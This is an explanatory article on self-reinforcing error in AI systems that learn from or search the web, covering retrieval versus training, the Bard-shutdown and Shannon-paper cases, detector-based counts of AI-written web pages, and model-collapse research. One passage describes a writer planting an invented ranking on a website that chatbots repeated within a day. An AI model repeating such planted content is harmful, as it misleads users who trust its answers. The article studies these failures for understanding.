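# Self-Reinforcing Error and Source Reliability in AI Systems That Learn From and Search the Web

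## How web text reaches an AI's answers and returns to the web

Self-reinforcing error in AI systems that use the web occurs when a false statement passes from a web page into an AI's answer, and from that answer into new web pages that other AI systems then read. These systems, which include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next piece of text and can therefore write answers to questions.

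A web page can influence an AI's answer in two ways. It may be part of the training data, the text the model learned from before anyone used it. Or the system may fetch the page when a user asks a question and give it to the model to answer from. This is called retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many chatbots use both, often in the same answer.

### Training

Training begins with a crawler, a program that follows links across the web and saves a copy of each page. The developer removes menus and code from these copies, discards duplicates and spam, and often scores the rest for quality. The model then receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next fragment and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that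 fragment slightly more probable. After training on trillions of fragments, the model can write fluently about most things that people have written about.

Once trained, a language model no longer has the web pages it learned from. Memon and West (2024) write in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* that a database stores a record and returns it, while a language model absorbs text in a less direct, more abstract way, which some people liken to lossy compression. No author, address or date stays attached to a fact. If a page named its source, the model may have learned to produce that name too, but only as more text. Developers also publish little about what they trained on. Shao (2025) argues in *New sources of inaccuracy?* that this lack of traceability makes it hard to explain or audit why a model gives a particular answer.

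Bjarnason's *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end* quotes a New York Times columnist who had a widely reported experience with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and later disliked how other chatbots described him. His theory was that developers had scraped the many stories about the episode, and that newer models had learned to associate his name with the demise of a prominent chatbot. His conversations with AI researchers supported this theory, and it may well be right, but it remained unconfirmed because a model's weights keep no record linking an article to an answer.

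### Retrieval

In retrieval, the system turns the question into one or more search queries. A search index returns a ranked list of pages, and software extracts the passages that seem relevant. The model receives those passages with the question, writes its answer from them within seconds, and may add links.

Researchers proposed the method partly to reduce hallucination, meaning false statements that a model produces without any source. But it introduces another kind of error, because a passage can lose its meaning when software cuts it out of a page. In November 2023, Memon and West typed "problems with abort" into Google's experimental AI search. The answer linked abortion to a fourfold risk of infection and cited an article in The Texas Tribune, but it reversed the article's comparison. The article gave that figure for women who had *not* ended the pregnancy after their waters broke too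 early, compared with women who had.

The page linked beside a sentence may also have played no part in producing that sentence. Maarten de Rijke, a professor of information retrieval at the University of Amsterdam, told Communications of the ACM that models often write first and look for supporting evidence afterwards.

| | Training | Retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from new page to answer | Usually months | Often a day or less for the search index to pick up the page, then seconds |
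| Trace of the source | None in the weights | Links, where the system shows them, and its own log of fetched pages |
| Removing an error | The developer has to retrain or adjust the model; deleting the page changes nothing in it | Someone corrects, deletes or demotes the page, or the developer changes how the system uses it |

People often confuse training with retrieval. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a writer who put an invented ranking of journalists on a personal website. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI and ChatGPT were repeating it. Despite the title, that speed suggests retrieval, since developers do not retrain their models overnight.

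### From answers back to pages

People publish chatbot output as blog posts, product reviews, news articles and captioned screenshots. Crawlers save those pages, and search engines index them like any others. As early examples, Memon and West noted that Google had indexed answers from Poe, a chatbot service run by the question-and-answer site Quora, and that Google Scholar was listing papers written by ChatGPT.

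In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles are written by a language model. Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles in the first days, many citing Wikipedia at the end. Within months Grokipedia's content was appearing in answers from ChatGPT and Claude, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*, which drew on tests by The Guardian. Perplexity and AI tools from Google and Microsoft were also starting to cite it, though it was still a minor source overall, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. So a sentence by a Wikipedia volunteer can pass through xAI's model, appear on a Grokipedia page, and reach a reader through another company's model.

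AI search tools sometimes cite text that a language model appears to have written. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract the text of 19,154 and ran it through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The flagged share was 27.8% of the sources for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

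The true share is probably higher. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tried Pangram on 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed about 31% of them (assuming that AI really did write all 105, which the researchers could not check). However, 140 of the 3,056 flagged pages fall in a category that can include people's writing with AI help. The figure shows that a lot of AI-generated text is returning to the web, but the study did not test whether the flagged pages were wrong, and plenty of AI-generated text is accurate.

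### Bing, Bard and a joke

In March 2023, the week Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, an error completed most of this loop in about a day. The steps below come from Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* (2023) and The Verge's *Google and Microsoft's chatbots are already citing one another* (2023).

1. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, joked that Google would shut Bard down within a year, a dig at the company's habit of closing its own products. Someone else used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the closure.
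2. On 21 March a Twitter user, Juan Buis, asked Bard how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard answered that Google had already done so, that same day, for lack of adoption. The humour had dropped out, and a prediction had become a past event.
3. Buis posted the answer on Twitter, and Windows Central wrote it up as an obvious mistake. This step lost nothing. It added the correction.
4. By the morning of 22 March, Microsoft's Bing chatbot was answering that Google had shut Bard down, with the Windows Central article as its source. The correction had dropped out, and so had the fact that the claim came from a chatbot.

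Windows Central traced Bard's answer to the joke comment. The precise date and the corporate-sounding reason are more like the fake news story, but Bard may have made them up. The published accounts do not establish where these details came from.

Sean Endicott, who wrote the article that Bing cited, described the aftermath in Windows Central's *Google Bard and Bing Chat made it look like I shared fake news* (2023). Bing had linked to his article without showing the headline, which would have revealed the mistake. After about a day, the chatbot declined to comment on Bard's status. Later it correctly answered that Bard was still running and cited the same article. Nobody had to take the article down, because it had been accurate from the start and the error was in how the system used it.

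### The paper Claude Shannon never wrote

The second case began with a hallucination. In the summer of 2023, chatbots were describing a nonexistent 1948 paper, "A Short History of Searching", by Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory.

1. The chatbots invented the paper. Their answers carried no sign that nothing stood behind them.
2. Daniel Griffin, an information science researcher, posted examples on his blog as a demonstration of chatbot error, with a disclaimer that they were untrue. As Sims (2023), in *AI hallucinations and can influence search results and other AI*, reports, he meant the disclaimer partly as a warning to machine scrapers. Here too the human step added the truth.
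3. Bing and Bard retrieved the blog page and described the paper as real. They dropped the disclaimer, and their answers gave no hint that language models had written the underlying text. Griffin reported the Bing result on 29 September.

Griffin had gone further than a disclaimer in prose. The record he later published as danielsgriffin (2023), in *Fact check schemas for my Claude Shannon hallucination test page*, includes a machine-readable label, dated 5 July, that rates the claim "False". The label uses ClaimReview, a short piece of code that, as Poynter (2025) explains, fact-checkers add to their articles so that search engines can recognise a fact check. It did not help. Quite possibly the model never received it, since retrieval software tends to pass on a page's visible prose and leave the code behind. (Google decided in 2025 to phase ClaimReview out of its search results.)

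Microsoft corrected Bing's answer and, according to Sims, explained that such errors are more likely on subjects people have written little about. Researchers call this lack of material a data void. The explanation fits the contrast with the Bard story, where news articles appeared within hours and any user could see that Bard was running. Hardly anyone except the person warning about the nonexistent paper had a reason to write about it.

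In both cases, Bing based its false answer on a page written solely to point out the falsehood. A correction has to repeat the error, and a system that extracts passages from pages can keep the error and leave out the correction.

### Circular reporting

Bing's chatbot had found several articles on Bard's supposed closure when it wrongly said that Bard had been shut down. As far as anyone can tell, the articles all went back to one answer that Bard had given one user. Journalists and intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, where several sources seem to confirm a claim but all derive it from a single origin.

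Seemingly independent reports that repeated the same bad information did serious damage long before chatbots. In October 2001 the CIA received a report that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq. A more detailed report followed in February 2002, and the CIA issued a third in March, all based on information from the same foreign intelligence service. The Pentagon's intelligence agency produced its own report. The British government published a similar claim that September, and President Bush cited the British in January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq. The Los Angeles Times review *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die* concluded that these reports rested on forged documents that an Italian former spy had been trying to sell. "People didn't realize it was the same bad information coming in different doors," one US intelligence official told the newspaper. British officials maintained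 that they had more than one source.

People who examined the documents themselves quickly recognised the forgery. French technicians did so in 2002. In February 2003, Jacques Baute of the International Atomic Energy Agency ran a keyword search and noticed that a 2000 letter from Niger's president referred to the 1965 constitution, although Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. Analysts who had only the reports could compare them with one another, and the reports agreed closely.

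### Three separate harms

People discussing AI text on the web tend to conflate three problems: false statements, loss of variety, and loss of provenance (the record of where a claim came from and who passed it on). Each can occur without the others, and they need different remedies.

False statements, such as the claim about the Shannon paper, are the most obvious harm. Checking that claim against the evidence shows that it is false, no matter how many pages repeat it.

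AI answers can become less varied even when every sentence in them is true, so fact-checking doesn't solve this problem. A traditional results page gives the reader ten or more links to compare. An AI search tool selects from those pages and writes one answer, and Memon and West argue that this selection inevitably reduces depth and diversity. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that the 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of all citations, with Wikipedia first, but that the tools also cited thousands of other sites, most of them only once. A similar concern in training is model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output lose variety and accuracy over several generations.

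An accurate claim can lose the record of where it came from. A model that learned a correct date in training cannot show which page supplied it, and a reader who finds that date on five AI-written pages cannot tell how many people, if any, checked it. An "AI-generated" label would restore part of the record but would not show whether the text is true. The record also has to be kept at each step. Griffin's page identified its quotations as false chatbot output, but Bing's answer repeated the quotations without that warning.

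## Measuring how much of the web is AI-generated

By August 2026, about a quarter of the web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that a language model had written or edited, according to the most careful estimate to date. Other recent estimates range from 9% to 50%, mostly because researchers count different things. Few pages carry a label showing whether AI wrote them, so all these estimates depend on detectors, which are programs that judge from the text alone.

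### How detectors work

Some detectors are classifiers trained on many texts of known origin to tell human writing from AI-generated writing. Open Pangram, a free program related to the one Allaham and Diakopoulos used, gives each text a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). The user chooses the score at which a page is flagged.

Other detectors test how predictable the text is. A language model tends to pick probable fragments, so a second language model can usually predict its text more easily than a person's. Binoculars, a free detector of this kind, measures how improbable a passage is to one model and divides that by how improbable another model's predictions for the passage would be. A low ratio suggests that AI wrote the passage. The test can wrongly flag human writing that a model has memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its Binoculars-based system flagged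 a website hosting the Bible, which is common in training data.

Predictability tests have also become less reliable at detecting text from newer models. Binoculars, one such test, worked well on AI-written sites in mid-2025. But after the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, Binoculars missed all 67 new sites that the researchers made with the tool. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. The commercial version of Pangram, a trained classifier, correctly distinguished 660 of the new Wix posts from 660 human pages. But checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, so large studies tend to use the free tools.

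A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-generated texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, measured both for the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages from before 2022, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that AI models wrote from a short prompt. When the models first read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the passages overall and about a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. A detector's sensitivity therefore depends on which model wrote the text and what the user asked for.

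### Correcting for the errors

The pages that a detector flags are a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives what statisticians call the Rogan-Gladen correction:

**true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

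Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 3% false positive rate, and someone runs it on 10,000 pages.

- If it flags 26% of them, the true share is (0.26 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 26%. The detector missed some 264 AI pages and wrongly flagged some 221 human ones, so the errors nearly cancel.
- If it flags 5%, the true share is 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2%. Of the 500 flagged pages, about 207 are AI-generated and 293 are human.

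The estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate when AI text is rare. If that rate were 4%, the second result would fall by half, to 1.2%, while the first would barely change. Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common. If it were 60% instead of 90%, the first result would be 40%.

The second case also shows that a flag on one document can be weak evidence even when the total is sound, because a formula for averages cannot correct a single verdict. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

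Detection errors start to average out when several texts from the same source are assessed together. He and Govindan classified whole websites using 15 pages from each. In tests with AI sites generated by older models, Binoculars alone recognised 87% of the AI pages, but the combined classification missed only 1.5% of the AI sites and wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human ones.

To use the correction, researchers need error rates for the kind of text they are measuring. They can find the false positive rate by running the detector on pages published before ChatGPT, where almost any flag is a mistake. Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a large set of recent web pages known to be AI-written. Researchers instead test the detector on AI texts they generate themselves, and must assume that these resemble the AI text people publish.

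### A corrected count of 5.1 million pages

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough count of this kind in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is a nonprofit archive that saves a large sample of the public web roughly once a month and supplies much of the text that AI developers train on. The researchers oversampled well-connected sites, which are rare, and then weighted the results to match the whole archive. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on short passages.

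The researchers tested five detectors and kept two. Open Pangram scored every page, and Binoculars also scored those containing English. They measured false positive rates on the 30 snapshots from before 2022. They had set both detectors to flag 1% of human text on standard test collections, but on real English-only pages Open Pangram flagged 4.5% and Binoculars 3.0%. Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To check whether some of the old pages were in fact AI-generated, the researchers ran the newest commercial Pangram on 20,100 of them. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

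They estimated sensitivity using collections of labelled AI text. Open Pangram caught about 72% of the English AI text in one large collection, but only 36% of the non-English AI text in another. The team excluded examples similar to Open Pangram's training data. Including them would have raised its apparent sensitivity from about 73% to 90%, and made the estimated AI share roughly a fifth too low. The team then used a statistical model in place of the formula above, with separate error rates for different kinds of page.

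The measured share for August 2026 was 23.6% of pages, counting both AI-generated and AI-edited text. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The rise was uneven. Visokay and colleagues grouped sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well-linked those sites are. The AI share was 11.6% on the most central sites, such as WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard, and 27.5% on the least connected. The least connected sites are mostly those of small businesses, local groups and individuals, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. The two least connected tiers held 70.5% of the pages and accounted for 78.8% of the increase.

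English-only pages reached 32.8%, compared with 17.0% for pages with no English. The figure was 29.5% on .com addresses and about 6% on .edu and .gov addresses. Differences in page length, language and connectedness explain only a small part of these gaps.

The researchers give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%, which understates the real uncertainty. After 2021, a rise in flagged pages can mean more AI text or more detector errors, and the data alone cannot separate the two. The main model assumes that the detectors' error rates shifted once, after the control period, and then stayed constant. Variants that kept this assumption gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2%. A model with no shift gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot, the team let the false positive rate drift gradually, and the estimates ranged from 9% to 22%. The pilot also estimated that AI text became rarer towards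 the end of the period, which is hard to believe.

A good second detector would help settle this, but Binoculars was close to useless on real web pages. In the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged, which is consistent with its failure on text from new models in He and Govindan's tests. The headline figure therefore depends largely on one free classifier. It is reasonable to read it as "about a quarter", but it is not reliable to a decimal place.

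The non-English figure is even less certain. It depends on Open Pangram alone, whose sensitivity was measured on output from 2023-era models in only some of the languages, and it ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% across the model's variants. The English figure was well above the non-English one in every variant.

### Why other counts differ

Four other counts are useful for comparison. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial version of Pangram on newly published English websites in the Internet Archive. Graphite, a marketing agency, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as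 Humans*. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit by Jenna Russell and colleagues of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers.

| Study | What it counts | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graphite | New English articles that are mostly AI-generated, early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, AI-generated or AI-assisted, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
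| Visokay and colleagues | New and old pages in all languages, AI-generated or AI-edited, August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | New English websites whose prose is mostly AI-generated, early 2026 | 21% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | New and old English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Russell and colleagues | American newspaper articles with signs of AI use, summer 2025 | 9% |

The largest difference is between new pages and all pages. Most web pages predate ChatGPT, or at least its widespread use, which lowers the overall AI share. In the Pew study's sample, the share rises from 10% to 35% when older pages are excluded. However, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a machine-readable date, according to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, so the 35% applies only to new pages with such dates.

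People often overlook this distinction when they repeat a figure. Graphite measured newly published articles, but Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* reports the result as around half of "all article-style web pages", which would include old ones.

The AI-generated share also depends on the type of page. Graphite counted only articles and listicles, not shop pages, forums or company home pages. The agency sells advice on search visibility, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its error rates. Its three detectors flagged under 2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and on average missed under 2% of the 6,000 articles it generated as a test. Those test articles came from plain prompts, which produced easily detected text in Epoch AI's experiment, so the detectors may miss more of what people actually publish. The share is lower in newspapers, at 9%,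 and Russell and colleagues found most of the AI use in small local outlets.

The 21% reported by He and Govindan is a minimum. It covers sites whose earliest sampled page dates from the first half of 2026. The figure for the first half of 2025 was 25%, and the apparent decline is probably due to Binoculars failing to recognise text from newer models.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues found for English-only pages is harder to explain, since both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl, a month apart. Pew scored the body text of every sampled page and reported the share flagged, without correcting for AI text the detector missed. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with a substantial main text, and long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to contain AI text. They estimate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they counted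 every page and did not extract the main text. That accounts for much of the gap, but Pew's figure is still below that range.

The studies also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages rose faster in that period than before. A flat share of new articles can still raise the overall share, because each month's articles join older pages, which are mostly human-written, but it would not make the overall share rise faster. Some of the growth probably comes from pages that Graphite left out. He and Govindan found that many of the mostly AI-written sites belong to plumbers, clinics and other service businesses.

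All the Common Crawl figures leave out what Common Crawl's crawler cannot reach, including most of the large social media platforms. Some paywalled sites also block the crawler, and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) points out that people presumably write most of the content there. The human-written share of the whole web could therefore be higher than these studies suggest.

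### What the share leaves open

AI detectors do not measure whether a page is true. Dolezal and colleagues compared the AI share in each month's sample of websites with the rate of false statements in it, and found no significant link. This is some evidence against a large effect, but a test on 33 monthly samples could easily miss a modest one. In their survey, 75% of US adults thought they were seeing more false information as AI content spread. The study also found less variety among AI-generated and AI-assisted sites, which were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were. Similarity was low in both groups, however (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 would mean the same content).

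The AI-generated share of the web also doesn't show what people read. Every page counts once, however many readers it has, and one owner can publish an enormous number of pages. For example, He and Govindan found 18 AI-written sites that shared an advertising account and together held over 290,000 posts, with each site covering one narrow topic, such as eggs. But readers do find such sites through search. In Bing's results for 10,000 how-to queries in 2025, 13.6% of the sites that researchers could classify were mostly AI-written.

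AI systems also draw unevenly on the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested four search tools that had access to the same web, and the share of sources flagged was almost four times as high for Copilot as for ChatGPT.

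## Mixing human and AI-generated text in training data

Training on the output of earlier models can lead to model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over several generations. The mechanism is clear in simple cases, but researchers disagree about how much collapse threatens models that learn from the real web. Much of the disagreement is about whether human text stays in the training data or AI-generated text replaces it.

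### A die that loses its faces

Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and then builds a second die whose weights match the results. If three of the ten rolls were fours, the second die lands on four 30% of the time. If no roll was a two, it never lands on two. The person rolls the second die ten times, builds a third from those results, and so on.

After the first ten rolls, there is about a 73% chance that at least one face is missing. A missing face has a weight of zero, so it never returns. More faces can disappear in later rounds, and it takes fewer than 20 rounds on average before every roll gives the same number.

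Each die stands for a model, and its rolls stand for the text that model writes. That text is the only training data for the next model. Every die matches its data perfectly, so the loss comes from sampling alone.

Larger samples slow the loss, but they protect common outcomes far better than rare ones. An outcome with probability q is absent from a sample of size M with probability (1 − q)^M. An outcome expected to appear ten times in the sample has about a 0.005% chance of being lost, while one expected to appear once has a 37% chance. Training data contains trillions of word fragments, so famous facts are safe for a very long time, but a fact that only one page mentions could vanish in a single generation.

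### A bell curve that narrows and drifts

The same thing happens with a normal distribution, the bell curve. Suppose a model knows the curve's mean and estimates its variance, or spread, from n samples. The next model estimates the variance from n samples that the first one generated. Each new estimate is the old one multiplied by a random factor:

new variance = old variance × F

F is an average of n squared random numbers. Its own average is exactly 1 and its variance is 2/n, so it may seem that nothing should change over time. But the factors multiply, and a rise and a fall of equal size do not cancel: 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. To see the long-run effect, take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For F close to 1, ln F is about (F − 1) − (F − 1)²/2. The first term averages zero and the second averages −1/n, so the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/n per generation:

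**typical variance after t generations ≈ original variance × e^(−t/n)**

With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance falls to 37% of the original after 100 generations and to less than 1% after 500. Xu, He and Cheng (2025) prove in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* that the variance tends to zero, but that its average squared error grows without limit because the variance becomes extremely large in a few runs.

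If the model also has to estimate the mean, each generation shifts the mean by a random amount, and nothing corrects the shift. The typical result is a narrow curve in the wrong place. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critique of the research on collapse, stress that the drift and the narrowing are separate failures. The distance from the original curve grows because the mean drifts, not because the spread shrinks. Of the harms of AI text described earlier, the drift corresponds to false statements and the narrowing to a loss of variety.

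Larger samples also slow the drift. Xu and colleagues show that if each generation trains on twice as much generated data as the one before, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice the error from the original data. If the sample size stays constant, the error keeps growing.

### The experiment in Nature

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known. It appeared in Nature in July 2024, a year after its first version. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the collection, the model then wrote the next 64, which produced an artificial collection of the same size. The next model trained on that collection and wrote another. The researchers ran the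 whole sequence five times.

They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally probable fragments the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the human articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on no human text, the paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Schaeffer and colleagues describe perplexity as rising, then partly recovering to a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

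Over successive generations, the models' output narrowed as more of it became text that the first model would have assigned a high probability. But some of it was text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

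Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare outcomes early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output barely resembles the original data. Their experiment shows both the narrowing and the errors in language models, but three design choices strengthened the effect. The model was tiny by current standards. It generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare wording at every step. In the main version, AI-generated text completely replaced the human text.

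### Adding instead of replacing

The existing web remains when a new model is released. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares replacement, in which each model generation's output replaces the earlier training data, with accumulation, in which that output is added to the original data and all earlier output.

The researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained each generation from scratch. When AI-generated text replaced the old data, each generation became worse at predicting unseen stories. When generated text was added to the old data, later generations did as well as the first or better. Because adding text also gives later models more data, the researchers tested replacing the old data with enough generated text to match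 the accumulated total. Those models still got worse, but more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original stories helped in a way that more generated text did not.

A linear model shows why. It learns a straight-line relationship from noisy data, generates new data with fresh noise, and passes that on. Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so after n generations the error is n times the first error. Under accumulation, the new noise in generation i affects only 1/i of the pooled data. It shifts the fitted line by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is the first error multiplied by

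**1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²**

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the first error under replacement and about 1.55 times under accumulation.

| Generation | Replacement, constant size | Replacement, growing size | Accumulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

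*Squared error in the linear model, as a multiple of the first generation's error.*

Accumulation limits the damage but doesn't remove it, since an error 1.6 times as large is still worse than the error from training on the human data alone. The models can also lose variety while their average error stays acceptable. In a test on images of faces, the accumulating models kept broad features such as gender but seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. The language test was unlikely to reveal this kind of loss, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its "real" data, the TinyStories collection, in the vocabulary of a small child, so it contained few rare things to lose.

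### An error that more data does not remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much bleaker conclusion: as little as 1% of AI-generated data can cause collapse, even when the other 99% is real. They too studied a linear model. A share p of its training data follows a slightly wrong rule, and c² measures how far that rule is from the true one. With n examples, d input variables and noise σ², the error is approximately

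**error ≈ σ² × d/n + p² × c²**

The first term shrinks as the amount of data, n, grows, but the second does not depend on n. Past some point, more data brings almost no improvement unless the share of AI-generated data falls towards zero. Giving AI-generated data less weight only postpones the problem, because the best weight for it also falls towards zero as n grows.

The formula also shows how small the effect can be. With a 1% share, the permanent error is one ten-thousandth of c², and with a 50% share it is a quarter of c². If σ² and c² both equal 1, the ordinary error falls to the permanent level at 10,000 examples per input variable in the first case and at four in the second. So "collapse" at a 1% share means that the error eventually stops falling, possibly at a level far too low to notice.

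The team also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories mixed with an earlier model's imitations of them. Models trained on a larger share of imitations improved more slowly as the amount of data grew. The researchers expected the improvement to plateau eventually, but they inferred this from the theory and had not reached that point in their experiments.

The two linear models are compatible, but they make different assumptions about errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error does not grow forever if the old data is kept. Dohmatob and colleagues found that AI-generated data leaves an error that more data cannot remove if the AI-generated data is always wrong in the same direction. Random errors differ from one generation to the next and partly cancel as the pool of data grows, while a shared, systematic error never cancels.

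Much of the wider dispute is about definitions. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight meanings of "model collapse", from any loss of performance to error that grows without limit. In one chart, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse, and another cited it as evidence that collapse had not occurred.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic collapse is unlikely, because developers keep their old data, add to it and filter it better over time. Schaeffer and one co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so this conclusion is not independent of it. They also argue that total collapse would be slow. In the die example, the number of rounds until one face is left grows in proportion to the number of rolls in each round. With roughly a quadrillion fragments of public text,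 people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. But this calculation is of little use for predicting the loss of rare facts, which disappear long before total collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare material to be lost, but say it is unclear how much or how fast.

Old archives only partly help with this. AI developers already hold large collections of text from before ChatGPT, and those collections will remain human-written. But a collection from 2022 contains no information about later events, discoveries or people.

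### How much AI-generated text to use

After studying the bell curve, the statisticians He, Xu and Cheng asked in a second paper, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), what a developer should do when new human data arrives each round but the old data is no longer available, for example because of privacy law. They trained each model on the new human data and on samples generated by the previous model.

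Suppose there are equal amounts of both, and the human data gets weight w. When the task is to estimate a mean, the long-run error, compared with using only the new human data, works out as

(w² + (1 − w)²) / (2w − w²)

The error is lowest, at about 0.618, when w is also about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. Pooling the data without weights, which means w = 0.5, gives an error of 0.667. The generated samples help here because they retain some information from the human data used in earlier rounds. He et al. prove that pooling without weights is never the best choice and can be very inefficient when most of the data is AI-generated.

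Developers can apply such weights only if they know which texts are AI-generated. For web pages, they must rely on watermarks or the imperfect detectors described in the previous section. The gain also depends on the generated data having no lasting bias, an assumption Dohmatob and colleagues did not make.

In practice, a model learns from the output of many models, including its competitors'. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. Human text is a source with no incoming arrows, so it stays stable. A model remains reliable over many rounds if everything it learns from can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a stable source.

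A model can collapse even when some of its training data is good. In one example, model A learns only from its own output, while model B learns from both a stable source and A. A collapses as its errors grow, and B collapses too because it keeps learning from those errors. By the same logic, a developer with a good archive could still pick up errors by training on another company's output.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that a group of differing models better resists the narrowing of ideas. However, Wu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that when every model learns from all the others, their performance can improve but their behaviour becomes more alike.

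### Checking generated text before training on it

In all these models, the developer trains on AI-generated text without checking it, but a developer can also check it first. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the correct answers but only 10% of the wrong ones. Almost 96% of the accepted answers are then correct. The checker, which might be a calculator, a test suite or a person, adds information from outside the loop, so the next model can learn from data that is better than the previous model's average output.

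Correct data can still be narrow. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. Even a perfect checker, which keeps only the correct answers, would leave a training set in which about 82% of the questions are easy.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on accumulated AI-generated maths exercises and assessed its skills one by one. The model improved at some skills that were already strong, such as answering questions about money, and got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra, a change that an overall score can hide.

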